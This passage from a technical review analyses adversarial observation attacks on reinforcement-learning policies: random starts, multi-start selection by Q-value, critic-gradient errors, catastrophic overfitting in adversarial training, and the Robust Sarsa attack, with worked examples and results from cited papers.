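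L(ŝ) = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues replace Σ with the identity matrix. The loss is then half the squared distance between the two actions.

The chain rule gives the gradient

∇L(ŝ) = J(ŝ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

where J(ŝ) is the matrix of derivatives of μ with respect to the observation. At ŝ = s the last factor is zero, so the gradient is zero however sensitive the policy is. FGSM takes the sign of zero and returns s unchanged. PGD from s computes the same zero gradient at every step and never moves either. The true state is the minimum of the loss, the worst possible starting point for an attacker who wants to maximise it. A researcher who overlooked this would report the unattacked return as the return under attack.

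The cross-entropy loss for DQN usually has a non-zero gradient even at the true state, because the softmax gives a* a probability below 1 there. A divergence between two discrete distributions has a zero gradient at that point in theory, but rounding errors can leave a tiny non-zero one, which the attack scales up to a full-sized step. This may be why FGSM worked with the stochastic MAD loss in Qiaoben and colleagues' Atari results.

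A very small random start is enough to give the MAD attack a usable gradient. Suppose the policy has one action, whose mean changes linearly, μ(s + δ) = μ(s) + w·δ. The gradient of the loss at a starting perturbation u is then proportional to (w·u)w. Its signs either all match those of w or are all reversed, and both directions change the action equally. A single step of size ε from a start that uses 1% of the budget therefore gives almost the best possible perturbation. But under gradient masking, the start has to be large enough to leave the region where the gradient is misleading.

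For a curved policy, the start can matter much more. Suppose a perturbation δ between −1 and 1 changes the mean action by δ + 0.5δ², with Σ = 1. At δ = 1 the action changes by 1.5 and the loss is 1.125. At δ = −1 the action changes by only −0.5 and the loss is 0.125. The attack moves from a positive start to δ = 1 and from a negative start to δ = −1, so half of all random starts reach only a ninth of the maximum loss. Trying several starts and keeping the best would almost always find the larger loss.

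Zhang and colleagues use Langevin dynamics instead of a single random start. They add Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step before taking its sign. The gradient is zero at the first step, so the noise alone determines the sign, and each coordinate moves up or down at random by one step size. This first step is the same as the first part of R+FGSM. From the second step on, the gradient also affects the sign.

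They report that the noise is enough to escape from s, though it doesn't guarantee finding the largest change of action. Noise at every step also slows the attack, whereas a random start disturbs it only once. If the noise's standard deviation equals the size of a derivative, the noisy derivative has the right sign about 84% of the time, and the average progress is 68% of what it would be without noise.

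The gradient steps cause most of the harm. For an ordinary PPO policy on Hopper, random perturbations alone lowered the return from 3,168 to 2,915, while the gradient-based MAD attack lowered it to 1,505.

### A good training attack can be a poor test

Random-start FGSM became known as a way to do adversarial training with little compute, because it perturbs each batch of images with a single gradient computation. Wong and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with several attacks at ε = 8/255. They tested every network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

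| Attack used in training | Accuracy under the PGD test | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the true image | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Random-start FGSM, α = ε | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random-start FGSM, α = 1.25ε | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Random-start FGSM, α = 2ε | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

These figures all come from a PGD test of the trained networks' robustness, so they don't show that random-start FGSM is a strong attack. Wong and colleagues likewise say that rough attacks can be sufficient for training, but that testing needs many steps and several restarts.

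Testing a classifier with the same attack used to train it can overstate its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues trained a classifier for handwritten digits on R+FGSM examples until it had over 90% accuracy under that attack, but its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 18.0%. When Wong and colleagues repeated this kind of training with ten random seeds, the result depended heavily on the seed: accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36.1 points. With a uniform start and a full step, it averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

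The two scores of 0.00% in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which a network gains some robustness early in training and then loses all of it within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such network through FGSM training. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made its robustness appear to double.

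The collapse is a sudden form of gradient masking. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It dropped sharply at the collapse. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same change in the losses that FGSM and PGD reach, which are similar early in FGSM training but far apart by the end.

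Researchers disagreed about why a random start helps prevent this. Wong and colleagues suggested that it exposes the network to more varied perturbations, including some from the interior of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and moving every perturbation to a corner of the box. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so perturbations from the interior were not necessary.

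They argue instead that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances. At ε = 8/255 and α = 1.25ε, their lemma gives the perturbation the same length as an FGSM step of about 7/255. Training with plain FGSM at that smaller step size gave 45.4% accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start. The collapse at α = 2ε also fits this explanation, because the perturbation then has its full length. If they are right, the random start helps in training partly because it weakens the attack, and a weaker attack is a disadvantage in a test.

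The random start also only raises the budget at which training collapses. In their experiments, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the accuracy under PGD was again 0%. They propose a training penalty called GradAlign, which keeps the gradients within the box aligned and prevented the collapse at larger budgets as well.

All these experiments date from 2020 or earlier and concern image classifiers. They don't show how often a policy trained on FGSM-perturbed observations would collapse in the same way. Checking for the collapse takes little compute: Wong and colleagues run five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images, and a batch of recorded observations could serve the same purpose for a policy.

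### Random starts with iteration and momentum

*ACADIA* (Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues, 2022) combined random starts with iterated attacks on DQN policies for three Atari games and PPO policies for the Walker robot. The attacks move each coordinate up or down at random by 2/255, then take 20 gradient steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The random start does little to weaken these attacks because the steps add up to five times the budget, and a coordinate whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge of the budget in the direction the attack favours after at most five steps.

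One version of the attack uses the plain gradient. A second uses momentum, following the sign of a decaying sum of all gradients so far. This can carry the search past small bumps in the loss. A third uses Adam, an optimiser that also adapts the step size.

The best evidence on the random start comes from comparing the momentum version with MI-FGSM, an existing momentum attack that starts at the true state. The table includes policies trained with RADIAL and ATLA, two methods for making policies more robust. The success rate is the percentage of steps at which the attack changes the action. For Walker, a change counts only if it exceeds a set threshold.

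| Policy | Success rate, true start / random start | Reward, true start / random start |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 75% / 99% | −20.5 / −20.9 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 100% / 100% | 0.6 / 1.6 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 100% / 100% | 3 / 0 |
| Walker, ordinary PPO | 100% / 100% | 76 / 52 |
| Walker, ATLA-PPO | 98% / 100% | 331 / 322 |
| Walker, RADIAL-PPO | 100% / 100% | −49 / −50 |

The random start raises the success rate substantially only on Pong, and even there the reward hardly changes. The Pong policy still scored 20.7 out of a possible 21 when FGSM changed 28% of its actions, but it lost nearly every point when 75% were changed, so changing another 24% could make little difference. The budget of 8/255 also leaves little room for differences between attacks, since it is eight times what Zhang and colleagues use for Atari.

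The kind of random start mattered even less. The PGD attack in the same comparison starts from a uniformly random point, while the plain version of ACADIA starts with a random sign step. On the RADIAL policy for Pong, both attacks changed 99% of actions and lowered the score to −20.9.

For the ordinary PPO policy on Walker, the drop in reward from 76 to 52 is large compared with the standard deviations of 4 and 3. But a single FGSM step from the true state also lowered the reward to 52, so the random start only made up for the attack strength lost by taking 20 steps with momentum. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower method based on numerical optimisation, lowered the reward further, to −7. Ali and colleagues ran that attack with an ℓ2 norm and the others with an ℓ∞ norm, so the lower reward may come from a different perturbation budget rather than a better search.

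## Why does choosing among several starts change the attack?

An attacker can run the same search from several random starts and give the policy only the perturbation with the best score. If the score is the attack loss, extra starts only make the search for a high loss more thorough. But the attacker can instead use a different score, such as the estimated Q-value of the action each perturbation causes. This gives the attack a second objective, which can separate harmful perturbations from harmless ones with the same attack loss.

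### The procedure and its cost

At each step of the episode, with the true state s, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw n starting points at random from B(s).
2. Run the same K-step gradient attack from each of them.
3. Pass each finished candidate through the policy to see which action it causes.
4. Compute the selection score of each candidate and show the policy the best one.

Adding the unperturbed observation as a candidate takes almost no extra computation, and it ensures that the chosen observation can't score worse than the unperturbed one.

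Each gradient step takes a forward and a backward pass through the policy network, and choosing among the candidates takes one more forward pass for each. Ten starts with ten-step PGD take 110 forward and 100 backward passes for every step of the episode. Scoring by Q-value adds ten forward passes through a critic. A test of 50 episodes with 1,000 steps each needs five million gradient computations, compared with 500,000 for a single start. The searches are independent, so a graphics processor can run them as one batch. For the small networks common in robot simulations, the extra starts may add little time.

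### How quickly the odds improve

Suppose one start succeeds with probability p. Then n independent starts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the earlier example of a curved policy, half of all random starts led to the larger change of action, so at least one of five starts would reach it 97% of the time. If only one start in ten succeeds on average (p = 0.1), ten starts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and the attacker needs 22 to reach 90%. With p = 0.01, the attacker needs about 230 starts to reach 90%.

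The formula applies to one state at a time, and using it with an average p overstates how often restarts succeed. Suppose p is 0.2 in half of the states and zero in the rest. The average is 0.1, but ten starts succeed in only 45% of states, and more starts cannot raise that above 50%.

The starts also have to be independent of each other, though some attacks are deliberately designed so that they aren't. The classifier attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) draws each new start at half the distance of the best perturbation found so far. This concentrates the search where it has already worked, but if the first success was a poor one, the later starts are based on its distance.

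Experiments on image classifiers show how much p can vary. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) attacked several handwritten-digit classifiers with 200 steps of PGD, first from one random start and then from 10,000. The last column below gives values calculated from the formula as if every image had the same p.

| Network | Accuracy, 1 start | Accuracy, 10,000 starts | If all images had the same p |
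|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 39.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% after 4 starts |
| Adversarial training | 92.7% | 88.0% | 2.3% after 50 starts |

Logit squeezing, a training penalty on large network outputs, had seemed to make the network robust, but most of that robustness disappeared once the attack had enough starts. On the adversarially trained network, nearly all the images that survived one start also survived 10,000. For those images, p was practically zero, either because no harmful perturbation exists or because PGD can't reach one from a random start. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

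A year earlier, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had found little reason to use many starts. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final perturbations were nearly at right angles, yet their losses were close together, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would find much higher losses, but accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist.

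The logit-squeezing result shows that the losses are concentrated like this only on some networks. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the losses from 10,000 starts for single images on a related network, and for some images only rare starts succeeded. Even where the losses are concentrated, a slightly higher loss can change the label of an image that the network was already close to misclassifying. This may explain why 10,000 starts still lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points.

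More starts are also not always the best use of computing time. On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 16.0% to 7.6% by using more and larger steps. Increasing the number of starts from one to 100 then lowered it only to 6.7%.

Restarts have since become a routine check on classifiers. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran its PGD attacks with three random starts per input. The attacks succeeded more often, but the comparison between the two types of network gave the same result.

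### Starts that differ in their effects

Random starts that are far apart as observations may still produce almost the same network outputs. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed choosing starts by the outputs they produce. For each start, their method picks a random direction in the space of network outputs and takes two gradient steps that push the outputs in that direction. The ordinary attack then begins from the resulting point.

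On a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, outputs at the diversified starts were on average 6.41 apart, compared with 0.38 for uniform random starts. With 20 starts and the same total number of gradient computations, switching to diversified starts lowered accuracy under attack from 46.06% to 44.45%. The attack improved slightly, but it needed 400 gradient computations per image, whereas a carefully tuned PGD attack with ordinary starts had needed 180,000 to reach 44.51%.

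The benefit is less clear for training. *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2020) uses similar starts in FGSM training. In its best version with random starts, accuracy under PGD rose only from 45.25% to 45.57%, while training took twice as long.

There seems to be no published test of diversified starts against a policy. The idea is easy to adapt, because the relevant outputs are the Q-values or the action. With a single continuous action, two starts would cover both directions, with one raising the action and the other lowering it.

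### The selection score as a second objective

A one-dimensional example shows why the selection score matters. Let the policy be π(s) = 2s and the budget ε = 0.1, and let the true Q-value in state s₀ be

Q(s₀, a) = −(a − π(s₀) − 0.1)².

Even without an attack, the policy's action is 0.1 below the best one and has a Q-value of −0.01. The attacker uses the MAD loss, which rewards any change of action.

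| Perturbation | Change of action | Squared change | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| +0.05 | +0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

A search that starts above s₀ ends at +0.1, and one that starts below s₀ ends at −0.1. Both change the action by 0.2, the most the budget allows, but the first leaves the Q-value unchanged at −0.01, while the second lowers it to −0.09. A search that stopped halfway to +0.1 would help the policy by raising the Q-value.

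The gradient steps are the same whether the attacker selects by the change of action or by Q-value. If the attacker selects by the change of action, the two candidates tie, so the attack picks the harmless one about half the time, however many starts it uses. If the attacker selects by Q-value, the attack fails only when every start lies above s₀, which happens 3% of the time with five starts.

An attacker can only choose among the candidates that the search produces. If the most harmful action were a change of −0.1, because it steers a robot into an obstacle that a larger swerve would clear, both finished candidates would miss it. The attacker can partly fix this by also scoring the intermediate points of each search. The gradient computation already gives the policy's action at each of those points, so the only extra computation is running the critic.

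If the policy chooses its actions at random, the score should average over them. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) writes this average as

Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Q̂(s, a),

where Q̂ is the estimated Q-value. The policy acts on the perturbed observation ŝ, but the estimate is for the true state s.

Many published attacks on policies produce only one candidate, so there is nothing to select from. The PGD attack in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) starts from one random point. One attack in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a single gradient step to lower the critic's estimate.

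### Sampling attacks on cart-pole and mountain car

Selection by Q-value dates at least to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017). They objected that the earlier FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues adds its perturbation without checking that it does harm, so their own attacks check every candidate.

They tested these attacks on policies trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values. It keeps a second copy of the Q-network, the target network, which changes more slowly during training. One task was cart-pole, a version of the inverted pendulum in which the policy can only push left or right. The other was mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.

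The naive sampling attack uses no gradient. At each step, it makes several copies of the true state, adds random noise to each, and finds the action the policy would take on each noisy copy. It then uses the target network to compute each action's Q-value at the true state, and keeps the noise that led to the lowest value. If none of these actions has a lower Q-value than the original action, the attack has found no useful noise.

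The gradient version computes one gradient of the attack loss at the true state. This loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's softmax probabilities and a distribution that puts all its weight on the action with the lowest Q-value, so descending it makes that action more likely. The attack then draws several random step lengths along this direction and, like naive sampling, selects among the resulting points by target-network Q-value.

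This is a random line search, because every candidate lies on the same line through s. It can correct a step that is too long. In the earlier quadratic example comparing FGSM with PGD, FGSM overshot the peak, and sampling step lengths would have found a point close to it. But if the gradient at s points the wrong way, all the candidates move the wrong way. A multi-start attack would instead compute new gradients from different starting points.

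For DDPG, the gradient version follows the critic's gradient in a form that Zhang and colleagues later corrected. They also describe the attack as taking K gradient steps and using the last point, without sampling step lengths. This description is closer to another attack in Pattanaik and colleagues' paper, plain gradient descent, which takes as many steps as the others take samples and uses the point it ends on. The "critic attack" in Zhang and colleagues' experiments therefore does not test the sampling attack.

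Pattanaik and colleagues report that gradient sampling lowered the reward the most on both tasks, followed by naive sampling. Plain gradient descent and the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues lowered it less. Naive sampling, which uses selection but no gradient, therefore did better than two gradient attacks without selection.

The evidence for this ordering is limited. Pattanaik and colleagues show it only as curves and don't report how many episodes or training runs they compared. Their gradient sampling also differs from the earlier FGSM attack in both its loss and how it selects a perturbation, so the gap could come from either.

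On cart-pole, however, the change of loss should hardly matter. The task has only two actions, so making the worst action more likely is the same as making the best one less likely, and the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction if both losses use the same network. The advantage of gradient sampling here more likely comes from choosing a good step length, or from details such as how each attack scales its gradient.

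The two sampling attacks may also have had different perturbation limits. As printed, naive sampling moves each coordinate by at most ε/2, so on mountain car, which has two coordinates, its perturbations are never longer than 0.71ε. The printed formula for gradient sampling omits ε, presumably by mistake. If its step lengths were meant to run from 0 to ε, its perturbations could be longer than naive sampling's, which would explain part of its lead.

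The number of coordinates in the observation matters even more. Random sampling works well with two or four coordinates but becomes very inefficient as that number grows. Pattanaik and colleagues used 200 samples when they trained policies against their attack. The following table gives the average gain of the best of 200 random points as a share of FGSM's gain, assuming a linear loss with equal derivatives and noise that fills the whole box.

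| Task | Coordinates | Best of 200 random points |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 73% |
| Hopper | 11 | 47% |
| Ant | 111 | 15% |
| Atari | 28,224 | 1% |

Naive sampling succeeds on cart-pole and mountain car, but that is no reason to expect it to beat a gradient attack on Ant or Atari. Selecting among several candidates can still help there, though only if they come from a gradient search.

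### The cost of a noisy critic

Selecting by Q-value is only as reliable as the critic's estimates. Suppose ten candidates cause equally harmful actions, and the critic's estimate for each has an independent, zero-mean normal error with standard deviation σ. The attacker picks the candidate with the lowest estimate, whose error is on average −1.54σ. That candidate looks about 1.5σ worse for the policy than it is, but it does no more harm than the other nine. This average underestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.56σ for two to 2.5σ for 100.

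Ordinary DQN training has the same bias in the other direction, because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates and so tends to overestimate. Double DQN reduces this bias.

If the candidates really do differ, selection still helps. Let their true Q-values be normally distributed with standard deviation τ, independently of the errors. The share of the apparent advantage that is real is then

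τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = σ and ten candidates, the chosen one looks 2.2σ worse than an average candidate and is actually 1.1σ worse, so choosing with even this noisy a critic is better than choosing at random.

However, the errors are usually not independent. The critic evaluates each action in the same true state, so two candidates that cause the same action get the same estimate and the same error. In an Atari game with six actions, the candidates can have at most six different errors, even with 1,000 starts. This limits the bias, but also prevents extra starts from averaging out a mistake.

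In the example with π(s) = 2s, the two candidates differ in Q-value by 0.08. If the critic's errors for the two actions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the attacker picks the harmless candidate 13% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2, this rises to 39%, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random. More starts would only produce the same two actions.

None of this biases the attacked return, which comes from rewards the policy actually collects. A poor critic makes the attack weaker, so the measured return is higher. The critic's own prediction, however, overstates the damage.

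Policies that choose actions at random add another source of noise. If the attacker scores each candidate on one sampled action, a candidate may be selected only because of the action drawn, and the policy will draw again when it acts. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a similar problem in a classifier that uses random noise and can refuse to label an image. Given enough attempts, the classifier is likely to reject even an unperturbed image at least once, so the paper uses one fixed set of noise vectors for each attack. An attacker of a policy can also fix the noise, or average the Q-value over the action distribution.

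### The worst candidate or the worst episode

A result labelled "worst of five restarts" can describe two procedures. The attacker may choose the best of five candidates at every state, or may run five complete attacks with one start per state and report the one with the lowest return. Both need five searches per state, but choosing at every state is usually much stronger.

Suppose a robot falls only if the attack succeeds at five states in a row, and each start succeeds with probability 0.3. With one start per state, the attack succeeds at all five with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Repeating the whole sequence five times and keeping the run that is worst for the robot raises this to 1.2%. Choosing among five starts at every state raises the chance of success at each state to 83%, and at all five to 40%.

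Selecting among starts at every state defines a single adversary, and its average return is a valid upper bound on the worst-case return. But the lowest return among several episodes also reflects chance factors outside the attacker's control, such as the starting position. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary PPO policy for Hopper averaged 3,168 without an attack, with a standard deviation of 542 between episodes. If these returns were normally distributed, the lowest of five would average about 2,540, even without an attack. A comparison is fairer if every attack faces the same starting conditions, so that only the attacker's random choices differ. Picking the worst of several separately trained policies instead measures how much results vary between training runs.

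Only one published experiment seems to have varied the number of starts against a policy, and it selects among complete runs. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without colliding. All four use the same policy, and each sees only the cells around it. The success rate is the share of robots that reach their goals in time. The attack is ten-step PGD from a random start, with steps that add up to twice the budget. Ahmed ran it five times on the same set of 30 episodes and reported the lowest success rate:

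| Policy | No attack | Lowest of five, ε = 0.2 | Lowest of five, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial training with a smoothness term | 95.0% | 82.5% | 75.8% |

These rates are 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with a single run, and the order of the three policies stays the same. But most of this drop could be luck. Each run covers 120 robots, and if their outcomes were independent, the lowest rate from five equally strong attacks would typically be 4 to 5 points below the average. The actual gap due to luck could be smaller, because the five runs share the same grids, or larger, because robots in one episode can block each other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the effect of trying five starts at every state, and nobody seems to have published that test.

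The choice of attack mattered far more than the number of runs. The PPO policy's success rate was 2.5% in the worst of Ahmed's 21 attack settings. Ahmed attributes this result to a single gradient-sign step at ε = 0.2. At the same ε, the worst of five runs of ten-step PGD left the success rate at 72.5%.

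## How does a Q-value-minimising adversary work, and when does it fail?

A critic can steer the search for a perturbation as well as choose among the finished candidates. For a true state s₀, a Q-value-minimising adversary looks for the observation ŝ in B(s₀) that minimises

Q(s₀, π(ŝ)).

The critic evaluates the action in s₀ because the environment is still in that state. The attack can fail if the attacker feeds the perturbed observation ŝ to the critic as well as the policy, or if the critic inaccurately estimates how Q changes with the action.

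### The gradient through the policy

For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, the chain rule gives

∇_ŝ Q(s₀, π(ŝ)) = J(ŝ)ᵀ ∇_a Q(s₀, a), with a = π(ŝ).

J(ŝ) is the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the observation, as in the MAD attack. MAD multiplies this matrix by the change of action so far, which pushes the action further in the direction it has already moved. The critic attack multiplies it by the slope of Q to find changes of action that lower the value. Zhang and colleagues start at s₀ and take K steps against the sign of the resulting gradient, keeping the critic's state input at s₀ throughout.

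A one-dimensional example shows the calculation. Let

Q(s, a) = 4s − (a − s)², π(s) = 1.2s, s₀ = 1 and ε = 0.1.

The best action in s₀ is 1, but the policy outputs 1.2, which has a Q-value of 3.96. The slope of Q at that action is −2(1.2 − 1) = −0.4. The policy's slope is 1.2, so the gradient of Q with respect to the observation is 1.2 × (−0.4) = −0.48. Because the gradient is negative, the attacker lowers Q by raising the observation to ŝ = 1.1. The policy then outputs 1.32, and the Q-value falls to 3.8976.

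The slope would have been zero if the policy had chosen the best action. With π(s) = s, for example, the attack has no gradient at the true state, although moving to either edge of the box would lower the Q-value from 4 to 3.99. This matters for DDPG because it trains the policy to increase its critic's Q-value until that slope disappears. In practice, a small slope usually remains at s₀, but its direction depends on the remaining training error. A random start moves the action away from the peak, where the slope is more informative.

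### Differentiating the wrong state

The DDPG attack of Pattanaik and colleagues uses a different gradient:

∇_s Q(s, π(s)) = ∂Q/∂s + J(s)ᵀ ∂Q/∂a.

The second term is the correct one. The first measures how the value would change if the environment itself moved to another state, which an observation attack can't cause. In the example, the first term is 4.4 and the second is −0.48, so the sum is 3.92 and the attacker now moves down, to ŝ = 0.9.

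| Observation | Action | True effect, Q(1, π(ŝ)) | Uncorrected objective, Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 3.9936 | 3.5676 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 3.9600 | 3.9600 |
| 1.1 | 1.32 | 3.8976 | 4.3516 |

The uncorrected attack moves the policy closer to the best action and raises the actual Q-value to 3.9936, even though its own objective falls from 3.96 to about 3.57. The sampling step that Pattanaik and colleagues add cannot correct this here, because every candidate lies below 1 and improves the action.

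The error is likely to matter most for well-trained policies. Their actions lie close to the critic's peak, so the second term is small and the first dominates. If the two terms are unrelated and there are many coordinates, about half of the coordinates would still move in a harmful direction by chance, and the attack would do little better than random noise of the same size.

Zhang and colleagues identified this error in 2020 and report that the corrected form is more successful, but give no figures for the difference. The error doesn't affect the cart-pole and mountain-car comparison by Pattanaik and colleagues, which used double DQN. Pattanaik's group used the DDPG version to train policies for Hopper and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, then tested those policies under changed physical conditions such as mass and friction.

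This mistake is easy to make in code, because a program that passes the same variable to the policy and the critic and then computes the gradient of the result includes both terms automatically. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, write the objective in the corrected form, with the true observation in the critic and the perturbed one in the policy.

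### The worst action in a finite list

For a DQN, Q(s₀, π(ŝ)) is constant except for jumps where the action changes, so the chain rule gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attacker has to use the gradient of a smoother quantity, usually the softmax probabilities.

The usual cross-entropy attack lowers the probability of the best action, while that of Pattanaik and colleagues raises the probability of the worst one by minimising

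L = −log p_w,

where w is the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state.

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 1.5 and 0. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to the network's outputs show how hard each attack pushes each Q-value up or down:

| Action | Q-value | Probability | Lowering the best action | Raising the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 0.57 | −0.43 | −0.57 |
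| Second | 1.5 | 0.35 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.08 | +0.08 | +0.92 |

Lowering the best action's probability raises the others in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the attack tends to push the policy towards the second-best action, the least harmful alternative. Raising the worst action's probability avoids this but is harder to achieve. If the attacker can move each output by up to c in either direction, the second-best action overtakes the best once c exceeds 0.25, while the worst action needs c above 1. Between these values, the policy loses 0.5 when the attack lowers the best action's probability, but nothing changes when it tries to raise the worst action's.

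Pattanaik and colleagues write that their loss is guaranteed to maximise the probability of the worst action. They prove that minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising that probability, but not that a gradient step achieves this, or that the probability can rise far enough within the budget to change a DQN's choice. An attacker can instead target each alternative action in turn and, among those the policy is actually made to take, keep the one with the lowest Q-value. In a game with six actions, this requires five searches per step.

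The choice of w also relies on accurate Q-values for bad actions. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that training has brought the estimates close to their optimal values, but acknowledge that this has no general proof for neural networks. A DQN takes its worst actions less often as training proceeds, so those estimates may be the least reliable. Their attack also introduces a smaller mismatch by computing the gradient through the target network, while the policy acts on the main one.

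If a policy has no Q-values, the attacker can try to make it choose an action it is very unlikely to take. Xiong and colleagues mention a version that targets the action least similar to the preferred one. The target action may still be harmless, as with the duplicate actions in Pong.

### Why minimising V(ŝ) answers a different question

Zhang and colleagues adapted the critic attack to PPO, whose critic estimates only V(s), by searching for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). They note that this doesn't match the problem, because a low V(ŝ) means that the policy would do badly if the environment were in ŝ, not that the action π(ŝ) is bad in s₀.

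In a driving task, an attacker who minimises V(ŝ) would make an obstacle appear on an empty road rather than make a real obstacle seem further away. The false obstacle gives a low value because a real one would be dangerous, but the policy only brakes and loses a little time. Making a real obstacle seem further away gives a high value, but the policy keeps its speed and crashes.

This is the same error as in the 2017 gradient. For a deterministic policy, V(ŝ) = Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which is the last column of the worked example's table. Minimising V(ŝ) in that example also leads to 0.9 and a better action. Zhang and colleagues explain the error by writing V(ŝ) as the highest Q-value in ŝ. This is true only for an optimal policy, but the argument holds for any policy.

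The attack can still do harm when an observation that the critic rates poorly also happens to cause a bad action. It lowered the ordinary PPO policy's return from 3,168 to 1,799 on Hopper, but only from 4,620 to 4,589 on Walker2d. Neither result shows how much harm a correct critic attack would have done.

The mismatch also weakens a comparison in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues trained their adversarial PPO baselines against this attack, on either half or all of the training steps. The Hopper policy that was attacked on half of its training steps scored 174 even when tested without an attack. This is evidence against training on observations that minimise V(ŝ), but it doesn't show how PPO would perform if trained against a correct Q-value attack.

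An attacker with a copy of the simulator can still use V correctly, because

Q(s₀, a) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The attacker applies each candidate's action to a copy of the true state for one step, then adds the discounted value of the resulting state to the reward. This gives a selection score. To get a gradient as well, the attacker needs a simulator that can be differentiated, or a separate critic for Q.

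### What the critic has to get right

A Q-value attack depends on how the estimate changes with the action, and a critic can have accurate values but the wrong slope. In the worked example, suppose the critic's error at s₀ is

0.01 · sin(100(a − 1.2)).

The critic's error never exceeds 0.01, or about 0.25% of the true value of 3.96. But the error's slope at the policy's action is +1, which changes the slope from its true value of −0.4 to +0.6. A single-step attacker would therefore move to 0.9 and improve the action. Temporal-difference training, the usual way to train a critic, directly penalises errors in the value but not in the slope, so a low training loss does not guarantee a good attack.

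Zhang and colleagues emphasise a related problem, in which a small change of action makes the critic's estimate fall sharply although the true value hardly changes. Suppose the critic in the example has a narrow dip at a = 1.15, where it estimates 3.5 instead of the true 3.9775. An iterated attack that reaches the dip would stay there, because every other action within reach has a higher estimate. The policy would then take a better action than it does without an attack.

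A third problem is gradient masking. If the critic's output is flat around the policy's action, the gradient is zero and the attack never leaves s₀. A flat policy output can have the same effect, because the gradient is a product of the two networks' derivatives. Many continuous-control policies limit their actions with a tanh function, which is almost flat near its limits. When an action is close to a limit, the gradient may therefore be too small for the computer to represent, even if the critic is perfect.

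All these failures weaken the attack. They also make the result depend on the critic, a network the policy doesn't use when acting. Two identical policies with different critics could therefore receive different robustness scores. Zhang and colleagues wanted a test that depended only on the policy, so they trained a new critic for the attack.

### The Robust Sarsa attack

Sarsa is a method for estimating the Q-values of the policy that is currently acting. Its name stands for the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The Robust Sarsa attack of Zhang and colleagues adds a penalty that discourages false dips:

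1. Freeze the policy and run it without an attack. Record a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy takes in s′.
2. Compute the temporal-difference loss, the sum over the batch of [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]².
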